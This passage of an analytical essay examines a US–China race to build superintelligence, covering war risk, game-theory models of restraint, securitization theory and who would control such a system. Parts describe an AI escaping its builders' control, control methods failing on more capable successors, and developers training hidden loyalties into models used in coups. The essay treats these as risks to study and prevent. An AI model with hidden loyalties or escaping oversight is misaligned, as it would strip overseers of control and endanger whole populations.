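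If both assumptions hold, the race could start a war. If the Chinese government expected an American superintelligence to leave it at America's mercy, it would have a powerful reason to stop the project before it finished. It could try cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

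They see three ways in which the United States might avoid this risk, and reject all of them:

- China might not realise what is at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project this big needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
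- China might expect to win, and so see no need to attack. But that requires a very close race, with no lead left to spend on safety.

China will keep pace if it can steal the American work, but security good enough to prevent the theft would give it more reason to attack.

A government might race to build superintelligence because it expects its rival to start trying later and hopes to finish before then. Aschenbrenner feared something similar in 2024, when he wrote about what China would do "once the CCP wakes up". This reasoning may still apply, since Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and mainly want to use AI throughout industry and public services. An American sprint to build it might change their minds.

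Nuclear powers also have strong reasons not to bomb each other's territory. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own bomb rather than attacking. War is therefore far from certain, but people on both sides of the argument accept that the danger is serious. Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least initially. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which Aschenbrenner compared to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960.

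A state that won the race without a war could still lose control of the system it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is overall, but argue that it would be both worse and more likely if the assumption behind the race is true and superintelligence could overwhelm every army. It would be worse because the system could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it. It would be more likely because the system would have to pull ahead of every other advanced AI too, which probably requires very rapid improvement, perhaps with AI systems improving themselves. Methods for controlling a weaker system might then fail on its successor, with little time to invent new ones. Competition would also draw people and chips away from research on control.

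A supporter of racing could argue that progress will be slower and easier to manage, but slower progress would also give rivals time to catch up, so coming first would matter much less.

The third danger is that, even if the United States avoids war and keeps control, the system would give someone in the country enormous power over everyone else there.

### Who would the system obey?

Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it lets people experiment and correct mistakes. He says he does not know what the right values are, and he does not claim that Americans have better ones. A dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would not have to fear a coup or an uprising, and could stay in power indefinitely.

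The same machines would work in a democracy, though. The few people running an American project might be in a company, the White House or the security services. As Katzke and Futerman point out, they would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over other countries.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and these people can refuse. AI systems that do their jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally. A developer might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys, and no one might notice until the model acted on it. Or a few people might keep the best systems to themselves for a few months and use them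 to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could counter. To prevent this, the paper proposes rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the best systems for several institutions so that no group has a monopoly.

Amodei shares much of this worry. He points out that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges able to switch them off, and he wants to ban their domestic use. He extends the warning to companies, and doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to them or to governments.

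A superintelligence built by a nation might not serve that nation, which weakens the case for a democracy building it first but doesn't destroy it. A democracy at least starts with courts, elections and a free press that could constrain whoever controls the superintelligence, while in a dictatorship one ruler or party already has most of the power. But those checks take time and some openness, and a state in a race is under pressure to move fast and in secret. An American crash programme might therefore give up much of what would make an American superintelligence preferable to a Chinese one.

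### What if only one side holds back?

Supporters of the race can reply that all this applies to China too. If the United States holds back and China does not, Americans still face a possible loss of control, and if China keeps control they face a superintelligence that obeys Beijing. Leavy (2026) objects to Amodei's proposal on these grounds in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the technology's "biggest risk" was China overtaking the United States, according to a report on Senator Jim Banks's website (Banks, 2026).

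This is a good reply to anyone who wants the United States to stop alone and indefinitely, but Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides should hold back together. They accept that a state does better to race if it expects its rival to race anyway. The reply is weaker against a temporary slowdown by the side that is ahead, because under Amodei's rule the United States would give up some or all of its lead but would not fall behind.

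Aschenbrenner called the idea of a safety treaty, under which both sides would hold back, "fanciful". He pointed out that in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could make deep cuts and still keep thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, however, one side could gain that lead by breaking the treaty with a secret crash programme. Katzke and Futerman answer that the other side would see the data centres such a programme needs. They acknowledge that this may not last, because better algorithms could shrink the project or let developers spread it over many sites.

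Many people working in the AI race do not think it is unstoppable. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter is little evidence that China would agree. But the claim that nobody can stop the race is a prediction about what governments will choose, and it is more likely to come true if governments believe it.

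### The view from a third country

Most people live in neither the United States nor China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's coalition on their behalf, because a catastrophic loss of control would affect members and non-members alike.

A woman in Brazil might have to hope that one of two foreign builders develops superintelligence before the other. Using invented numbers, suppose the harm to her is 100 if either builder loses control of its system. Builder A loses control with probability 0.2, and if it keeps control, the harm to her from its use of the system is 5. Builder B is less careful and more hostile, so it loses control with probability 0.3, and the harm to her if it keeps control is 40.

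| Builder | Expected harm from loss of control | Expected harm from an obedient system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 24 |
| B | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 58 |

Which state builds superintelligence first matters a great deal to her, since B is more than twice as dangerous to her as A. But of her expected harm of 24 from A, 20 comes from the case in which A loses control, where it makes no difference which state built it. If A became perfectly kind to Brazilians, her expected harm would fall only to 20, whereas halving A's chance of losing control would reduce it to 14.5.

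If B were certain to build a superintelligence unless A got there first, she should want A to hurry, even if hurrying raised A's chance of losing control to 55%, because her expected harm from A would still be slightly less than from B. But suppose that B might hold back if A did, and that she loses nothing if nobody builds one. (This ignores the benefits of superintelligence and the risk of a war over it.) A's restraint would then be better for her whenever B's chance of going ahead anyway was below about 41% (24 divided by 58).

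## Why states race towards a danger they share

If builder A held back, builder B might still go ahead, because B's choice depends partly on what it expects A to do. A faces the same problem. Two governments can each fear a superintelligence that nobody controls, know that the other fears it too, and still both build one. A game with two states and invented payoffs shows when to expect this outcome.

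### A game with two builders

Each of two states either builds a superintelligence or holds back. If anyone loses control, each state loses 100. If the system obeys its builder, the builder gains 20 and the other state loses 40. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If both hold back, each gets 0. Let p be the chance of losing control if one state builds, and p′ the chance if both do. p′ will usually be higher than p, because a state in a race has less time for safety work.

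A state that builds alone can expect 20(1 − p) − 100p, or 20 − 120p. One that holds back while its rival builds can expect −40(1 − p) − 100p, or −40 − 60p. If both build, the winner's 20 and the loser's −40 average −10, so each can expect −10(1 − p′) − 100p′, or −10 − 90p′.

| p and p′ | Both hold back | Build alone | Hold back while rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 0 | 14 | −43 | −19 |
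| 30% and 40% | 0 | −16 | −58 | −46 |
| 60% and 80% | 0 | −52 | −76 | −82 |

At 5% and 10%, a state does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 14 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −19 instead of −43 if the rival builds. So both build and each gets −19, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet.

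At 30% and 40%, a state would rather hold back if its rival does, because building alone now gives −16. But if the rival builds, building too (−46) is still better than holding back (−58). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do.

At 60% and 80%, a state always does better by holding back. Even when its rival is building, holding back (−76) is better than joining in and adding to the risk (−82).

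The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when building alone is worth nothing, which happens when 20 − 120p = 0, or p is about 17%. Below that threshold, a state builds even if it is certain that its rival won't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives the same rule from a nearly identical game. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

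The 40 that a state loses when its rival wins does not affect this threshold. The terrible consequences of a Chinese victory, which people who favour racing often cite, are a reason to build only if China might build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

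Models with quite different assumptions produce a similar pattern. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare the shared harm from a rushed system, c, with what a country expects to gain by rushing, (0.5 − x)(A − B). Here A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, and x is the chance that a careful country still beats one that rushes. If rushing raises a country's chance of coming first only from 50% to 60%, it expects to gain a tenth of the difference between A and B. If c is smaller than the expected gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is larger, restraint can be stable.

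*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its model, a pause is temporary and someone still wins afterwards, but safely. The paper's formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states when the winner takes the whole prize and there is little technological uncertainty. Each state then holds back alongside a restrained rival if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival is racing, the state holds back only if it thinks losing control is at least about 8.9 times as bad.

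### Enforcement, reassurance or information

The right policy depends on which game the states are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state gains 14 by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so the agreement needs penalties large enough to cancel that gain. In the assurance game, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so each needs reassurance that the other will comply. If holding back is always better, states need only know how dangerous the technology is.

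A state does not need to be certain that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At risks of 30% and 40%, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that its rival will. At risks of 20% and 30%, it would need to be 79% sure. Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the same point about verification in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, arguing that the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty states can tolerate about each other's compliance.

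Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller similarly argues that a state could attack a rival's AI project because it fears the rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

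Two states may also disagree about p. Suppose A believes the risks are 30% and 40%, while B believes they are 5% and 10%. B will build regardless of what A does. If A knows this, it will build too, even though it would have held back if B had been more worried. So one optimistic government is enough to start a race. If A instead believed the risks were 60% and 80%, it would hold back and could only hope that B's lower estimates were right.

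A would do best to change B's mind, but B has good reason to distrust a warning from a rival that would benefit if B stopped. Experiments that B can repeat should be more convincing than speeches. But even good evidence may come too late. If B raised its estimates to 30% and 40%, the two states would be in an assurance game, where a race already under way can continue because each state expects the other to keep racing.

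The states might also agree about the risk without knowing that they agree. Abraham and colleagues therefore want both sides to establish common knowledge, so that each knows what the other believes and knows that the other knows it too, which requires them to talk. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after the last official one.

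Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners. In the game, Kreps's advice could make beliefs more accurate but also raise p′. That seems a bad trade unless openness is much easier to achieve than it has been so far.

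### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and provoke them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used this idea to explain why states that want only to be safe may still threaten each other. A person can put bars on their windows without alarming the neighbours, but before the First World War, a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut Germany off from its colonies.

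Jervis illustrated the problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter may leave because he fears that another will, and if he admits this fear, he gives the others a reason to leave first. States have a further problem, since a government that sincerely promises restraint cannot bind its successors.

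How far a state can safely trust others depends heavily on what it would lose if they cheated. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that letting the Soviets have the bomb first would almost certainly be catastrophic. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a state that waited might never be able to respond.

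In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis adds that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. An obedient superintelligence would probably meet neither condition. A system that can find every weakness in its owner's computers can also find those in a rival's, and a foreign state cannot tell from satellite images of a data centre's roof what the system inside is for. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

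Governments can also make the dilemma worse by overlooking an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, and recommended building, but never considered that neither might build. People make the same mistake when they compare an American superintelligence only with a Chinese one.

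### When the shared danger cancels out

David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger will not restrain a race that has begun. The payoff example gives the same result if a second builder adds nothing to the risk, so that p′ = p. When its rival builds, a state gets −40(1 − p) − 100p if it holds back and −10(1 − p) − 100p if it builds too. The expected loss from losing control, 100p, is the same either way, so building is better by 30(1 − p), however large that loss is.

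Tan gets this result from a model of when competitors choose to deploy artificial general intelligence. Under a range of conditions he calls the "suicide region", rational competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. But the break-in at Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, which suggests that a warning can at least change what a competitor asks for.

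Tan's argument assumes that the rival will race whatever happens. He contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues' model, in which countries decide before a race begins and a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. The danger also cancels out of a country's choice only if joining the race adds nothing to it. In the payoff example, where the risk with one builder (p) is 30%, holding back becomes better even against a racing rival once the risk with two (p′) exceeds about 53%. The amount of risk a second builder adds therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it.

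Tan suggests changing the incentives by making states or companies pay heavy damages for unsafe deployments, or by requiring the winner to share the prize. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan thinks the threat of damages would still deter developers, because they cannot know beforehand whether humanity would survive a failure.

In the payoff example, sharing can remove the reason to race. If the winner could credibly promise to leave the loser no worse off than before, the loser would get 0 instead of −40. At risks of 30% and 40%, holding back while the rival built would then be worth −30 and joining the race −34, so holding back would be better whatever the rival did. At 5% and 10%, sharing would not help, because a state would still build even if its rival held back. A state with overwhelming power could also easily break its promise.

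### How much safety a racer gives up

So far the states have chosen only whether to build, but they also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this second choice in the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

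A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = µ/(en), and

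chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. Otherwise the teams are fully safe and the chance is zero. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

The paper has other formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
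|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The risk is generally higher when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can then see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

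With five ignorant teams, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The payoffs in the two-state game correspond to e = 0.5, since losing to a rival (−40) is halfway between winning (20) and catastrophe (−100).

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not show that rivals should keep their progress secret, because its teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low, only slowing down is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between.

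Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. So although knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners, seeing what the rival does lets the team hold back on the condition that the rival does too. The second effect seems more important for governments, because they can change course. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a race could still happen even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI.

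People may race even when they don't enjoy taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices came from early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind. But an unsafe choice raised only the participant's own risk of a setback, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when the danger is shared.

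A race also favours those prepared to abandon safety, who may finish first, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. The paper suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### The least careful and the most optimistic

Safety from an uncontrolled superintelligence is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety does not reduce another's. Economists usually assume that everyone's contributions to a public good add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two other kinds of public good. He imagined an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so he called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, such as shooting down a single incoming missile, only the best effort counts.

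Scott Barrett applied these ideas to global problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot good, because one successful mission would save everyone.

Restraint in building superintelligence is mostly a weakest-link good, since one builder that loses control endangers every state that held back. But restraint is harder to achieve than smallpox eradication, because a state may hope to gain a lot from superintelligence, while no country gained anything by keeping smallpox. One state's restraint still reduces the risk when others build. In the earlier example of five developers with a 10% risk each, the total risk would fall from 41% to 34% if one of them stopped.

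Alignment research is closer to a best-shot good. One laboratory that found a reliable method could publish it and protect people everywhere, and a large state might pay for the work even if nobody else did. But every builder would then have to use the method, so the weakest-link problem returns if it is slow or expensive.

Some states might build superintelligence even if all of them wanted only what was best for humanity. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone and each judges independently whether the action is a good idea. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and is also the member most likely to have underestimated the danger.

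Suppose the true risk is 25%, and each state builds superintelligence if it thinks the risk is below the 17% threshold. Each state's estimate is right on average but has a typical error of eight percentage points. One state alone would then build by mistake about 15% of the time. The chance that at least one state builds is 28% with two states, 55% with five and 80% with ten. Penalties and promises would not address the cause, because nobody is trying to cheat. The states could instead pool their estimates, or agree that nobody builds unless most of them think it safe. If they all rely on the same evidence, adding more states raises the chance less, but they may all make the same mistake.

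### How far national self-interest goes

A government that cares only about its own citizens undercounts the deaths in a global catastrophe. The United States has about 342 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or roughly 4%. If its government counted only American deaths, it would understate the death toll of human extinction about 24-fold.

Even a government that counted only its own citizens' deaths would have reason to spend a great deal on preventing extinction. A 1% risk of extinction means about 3.4 million expected American deaths, more than twice as many as in all the country's wars so far. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, removing the risk would be worth about $44 trillion to Americans alone, well over a year of the country's economic output.

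The undercounting matters more when a state decides whether to build. The 17% threshold is based only on the state's own loss of 100. If a state the size of the United States gave everyone's life equal weight, it would count a loss of about 2,400, and the threshold would fall to 20/2,420, or 0.8%. This ignores how an obedient system would affect other countries. At risks between 0.8% and 17%, building alone serves the national interest but not humanity's. Above 17%, holding back serves both if the rival also holds back.

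Politicians may not weigh even their own citizens' lives this way. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party also wants to win the next election, which can make it favour short-term gains over what is best for the country.

A government may also think that defeat is as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If they counted only American deaths, and China were equally likely to lose control, they would not build. Restraint would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2% (10% of 20%), and expected American deaths from about 34 million to 7 million. Building would save American lives only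 if China were more than five times as likely as the United States to lose control.

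## National security or the security of humanity

Whether a state races to build superintelligence depends partly on which danger its government sees as the threat to its survival. International relations researchers have a theory of how governments come to see a danger that way.

### How something becomes a security matter

The number of deaths alone does not determine whether something is a security matter. Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, gives an example in his essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). If smoke from a coal power station near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station. But if a missile from across the border killed five people, the country might well bomb the launch site.

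Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in a 1998 book. Securitization begins when somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that it could not otherwise justify, such as secrecy or detention without trial. The referent object is the thing whose survival is said to be at stake, usually a state but sometimes a single person or all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a successful securitization shows only that somebody was persuasive, not that the threat is real. An audience may also never be persuaded that a real threat exists.

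In 2009 Buzan and Wæver wrote about macrosecuritization, in which the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state. People then treat many smaller threats as parts of one great threat, as governments in the Cold War treated local conflicts as part of the contest between communism and the West. Buzan and Wæver thought that states and civilisations were more durable referent objects than humanity, because a clear rival strengthens a group's identity and humanity as a whole has no rival. Superintelligence might be an exception, since people who want to protect humanity from it often describe it as a hostile agent.

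The 22 leaders who called for an international institution in September 2026 were attempting a fairly mild macrosecuritization. They most needed to persuade the governments that could stop the leading developers, and Trump rejected their call the next day.

### Existential security

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wanted governments to take the survival of humanity as seriously as the survival of the state. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a framework for this and contrasted it with the older frameworks of national security, which protects the state, and human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s and which protects individual people.

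| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose survival | The state | Individuals | Humankind, including later generations |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Poverty, disease, repression and violence | Dangers of human making that could end civilisation or the species |
| Main means | Armed force, alliances and deterrence | Development, aid and legal rights | Mutual restraint and resilience |

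A defence ministry concerned with national security would count a huge new data centre at home as a strength, but if it were concerned with existential security, it would also have to count the data centre as a possible danger to its own citizens.

National security and the security of humanity can overlap. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues, in the context of nuclear weapons, that a state that neglects humanity's survival also fails at the main task of national security, because if humanity does not survive, neither will the state. But a state that neglects national security can also be destroyed while humanity survives, so governments have reason to worry about both.

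### Sears's ten cases

In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Sears asked why the great powers so often fail to treat threats to humanity as such. He examined ten attempts to make them do so. Four concerned nuclear weapons (international control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter and a complete ban), four concerned the environment (the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity), and the other two concerned biological weapons and AI. He studied three of the ten in detail and the rest more briefly.

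Sears found that each time, some argued that the danger threatened everyone, so states had to restrain themselves, while others argued that a rival threatened the nation, so the nation had to be strong. Attempts failed when the great powers could not agree on the first argument, usually because the second had prevailed. After the Second World War, for example, international control of atomic energy had some early support, but each side came to fear losing an arms race more than it feared the weapons themselves. Futerman counts efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

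This is a plausible pattern, but ten cases cannot show that the national argument caused the failures. Rivalry might cause both, since governments that already distrust each other will talk about national security and struggle to cooperate. The successes may also have other explanations. Companies found substitutes for most uses of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, so states could give up the gases fairly cheaply. States with nuclear weapons have a selfish reason to stop others getting them, so in that case the national argument probably helped.

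The thesis also defines failure partly by whether an attempt leads states to reduce the danger enough. Futerman conceded to readers of his essay that this definition is slippery. States might deal with a danger effectively without being persuaded that humanity's survival was at stake.

Lewis-Jones explains the nuclear cases differently, arguing that deterrence has become a routine that gives states "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are and what to expect, and that they cling to it even though it endangers them. If this is right, better arguments about humanity will not be enough to make them disarm. The outlook might be better for superintelligence, because no state has yet spent decades building its defences and its self-image around it.

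AI had the least history of any of the cases. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Sears had proposed a separate paper about superintelligence and great-power politics but died before writing it.

### Does talk of national security create the race?

Futerman uses Sears's work to criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States must build superintelligence first. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger from AI. Counting words is a crude method, and Aschenbrenner did not ignore that danger. *Situational Awareness* argues that every month of lead would also matter for safety. But he treated China as the main threat and safety as a benefit of staying ahead of it.

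Futerman's more important claim is that writing of this kind helps to create the race it describes:

1. Building superintelligence may cost so much that it needs a huge government project, which a government would pay for only if it thought the nation's survival depended on it.
2. Officials who believe this will race even if nobody else is racing. The United States carried on with the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project had failed, and it later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.
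3. The rival sees the project and responds, which seems to prove that the first government was right to worry.
4. By then, neither side trusts the other enough to pause or to build something jointly, and the scientists who want more caution have lost their influence to the security agencies.

Step 1 looks weaker now than in 2024, because private companies have paid for most frontier AI without any such project. But the other steps don't depend on who pays.

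Futerman also sees a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to slow down at the dangerous moments. Aschenbrenner would first have to convince officials that the country's survival depends on staying ahead, and then convince them to give up part of the lead. Amodei has made both arguments, calling for a democratic lead in 2024 and a slowdown in 2026. But a security agency whose budget and purpose depended on the race might find it harder to support a slowdown than Amodei, who runs a company.

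Supporters of the national framing can reply that the rivalry already existed. The United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, well before Aschenbrenner's essays. It is also less clear now that China is staying out of the race. Kyle Chan testified in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that view increasingly hard to sustain. The Five-Year Plan now treats general intelligence as a separate track from general-purpose large models. The timing alone cannot show whether China was always going to pursue general intelligence or is responding to two years of Americans talking about winning, as Futerman would expect.

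Another reply is that governments find money and act quickly when they think national security is at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of this. It is easier to get one state to act than to get many to agree, and what one state does for its own safety can protect others. A government afraid that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons might require its developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make every country safer. It might also force companies to protect their models from Chinese spies, and so from criminals too.

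They conclude that whose security a government wants to protect matters less than what it sees as the threat and what it does about it. That seems right, and it usefully narrows Futerman's criticism to governments that see a rival state as the main threat and so have reason to race. A government that thinks only of its own citizens, but sees uncontrolled AI as the main threat to them, has good reason to be cautious and to want other countries to be cautious too.

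He also answers the point about speed by arguing that many useful measures don't need the language of survival. Better computer security and limits on the spread of models could go through ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that President Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, as makers of medicines and aircraft normally do. They think that registering and controlling every AI system above a certain capability would probably need more than ordinary politics.

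### Who speaks for humanity?

The species-level framing has dangers of its own. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's 2020 article with the same main title, warn that powerful people could pursue their own interests while claiming to act for everyone. No institution represents humanity as a whole, so somebody has to decide what humanity needs and which measures are justified. Hobson and Corry worry that a global security elite, working within the existing hierarchy of states, would make those decisions.

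They point out that the word "humanity" has been used to exclude people. Colonial powers classed some peoples as "savages", closer to nature than to humanity, and committed violence in the name of civilisation. Talk of a single humanity can also hide that some people create extreme risks while others are more exposed to them. With superintelligence, a handful of companies in two countries create most of the risk, but the phrase "humanity's reckless race" implies that eight billion people share the blame.

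Hobson and Corry draw partly on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who made a similar point about war. In *The Concept of the Political*, he argued that a state which claims to fight for humanity is taking over a universal word for its own use. It can then treat its enemy as an enemy of humanity, to whom the ordinary limits don't apply. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, but his argument doesn't depend on his character. A state that bombed a foreign data centre "for humanity" might also be destroying its main competitor, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which was the real motive.

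In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related criticism of researchers, arguing that the study of existential risk relies on a moral outlook that most people do not share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of existential risk covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", but people disagree about which developments are desirable. Someone who thinks humanity ought to settle the galaxy could call humanity living peacefully on Earth forever an existential catastrophe, and demand emergency measures to prevent it.

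This matters less for the claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone, since nearly everybody wants to avoid that, whatever they think about the galaxy. It matters more when people decide what to give up to avoid that outcome. Hobson and Corry's most worrying example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might let small groups destroy civilisation. One response Bostrom considered was surveillance of everyone on Earth, with police ready to intervene before anyone could act.

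Controlling superintelligence would not require anything like that at present. Futerman notes that a moratorium would directly affect far fewer people than action on climate change. Inspectors could concentrate on a few companies and their data centres. But if better algorithms eventually made it possible to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban might require much wider surveillance, and Hobson and Corry's warning would become much more serious.

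National governments can abuse their claims in the same way. A president who invokes "the nation" or "the free world" also speaks for many people who never agreed. But citizens of a democracy can vote that president out, whereas nobody has a comparable way to dismiss a person who claims to speak for humanity.

### Twenty-five American texts

In an article in a Colombian journal, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how people in the United States talk about AI and security. They chose 25 "speech acts" by government bodies, scientific and technical groups or experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

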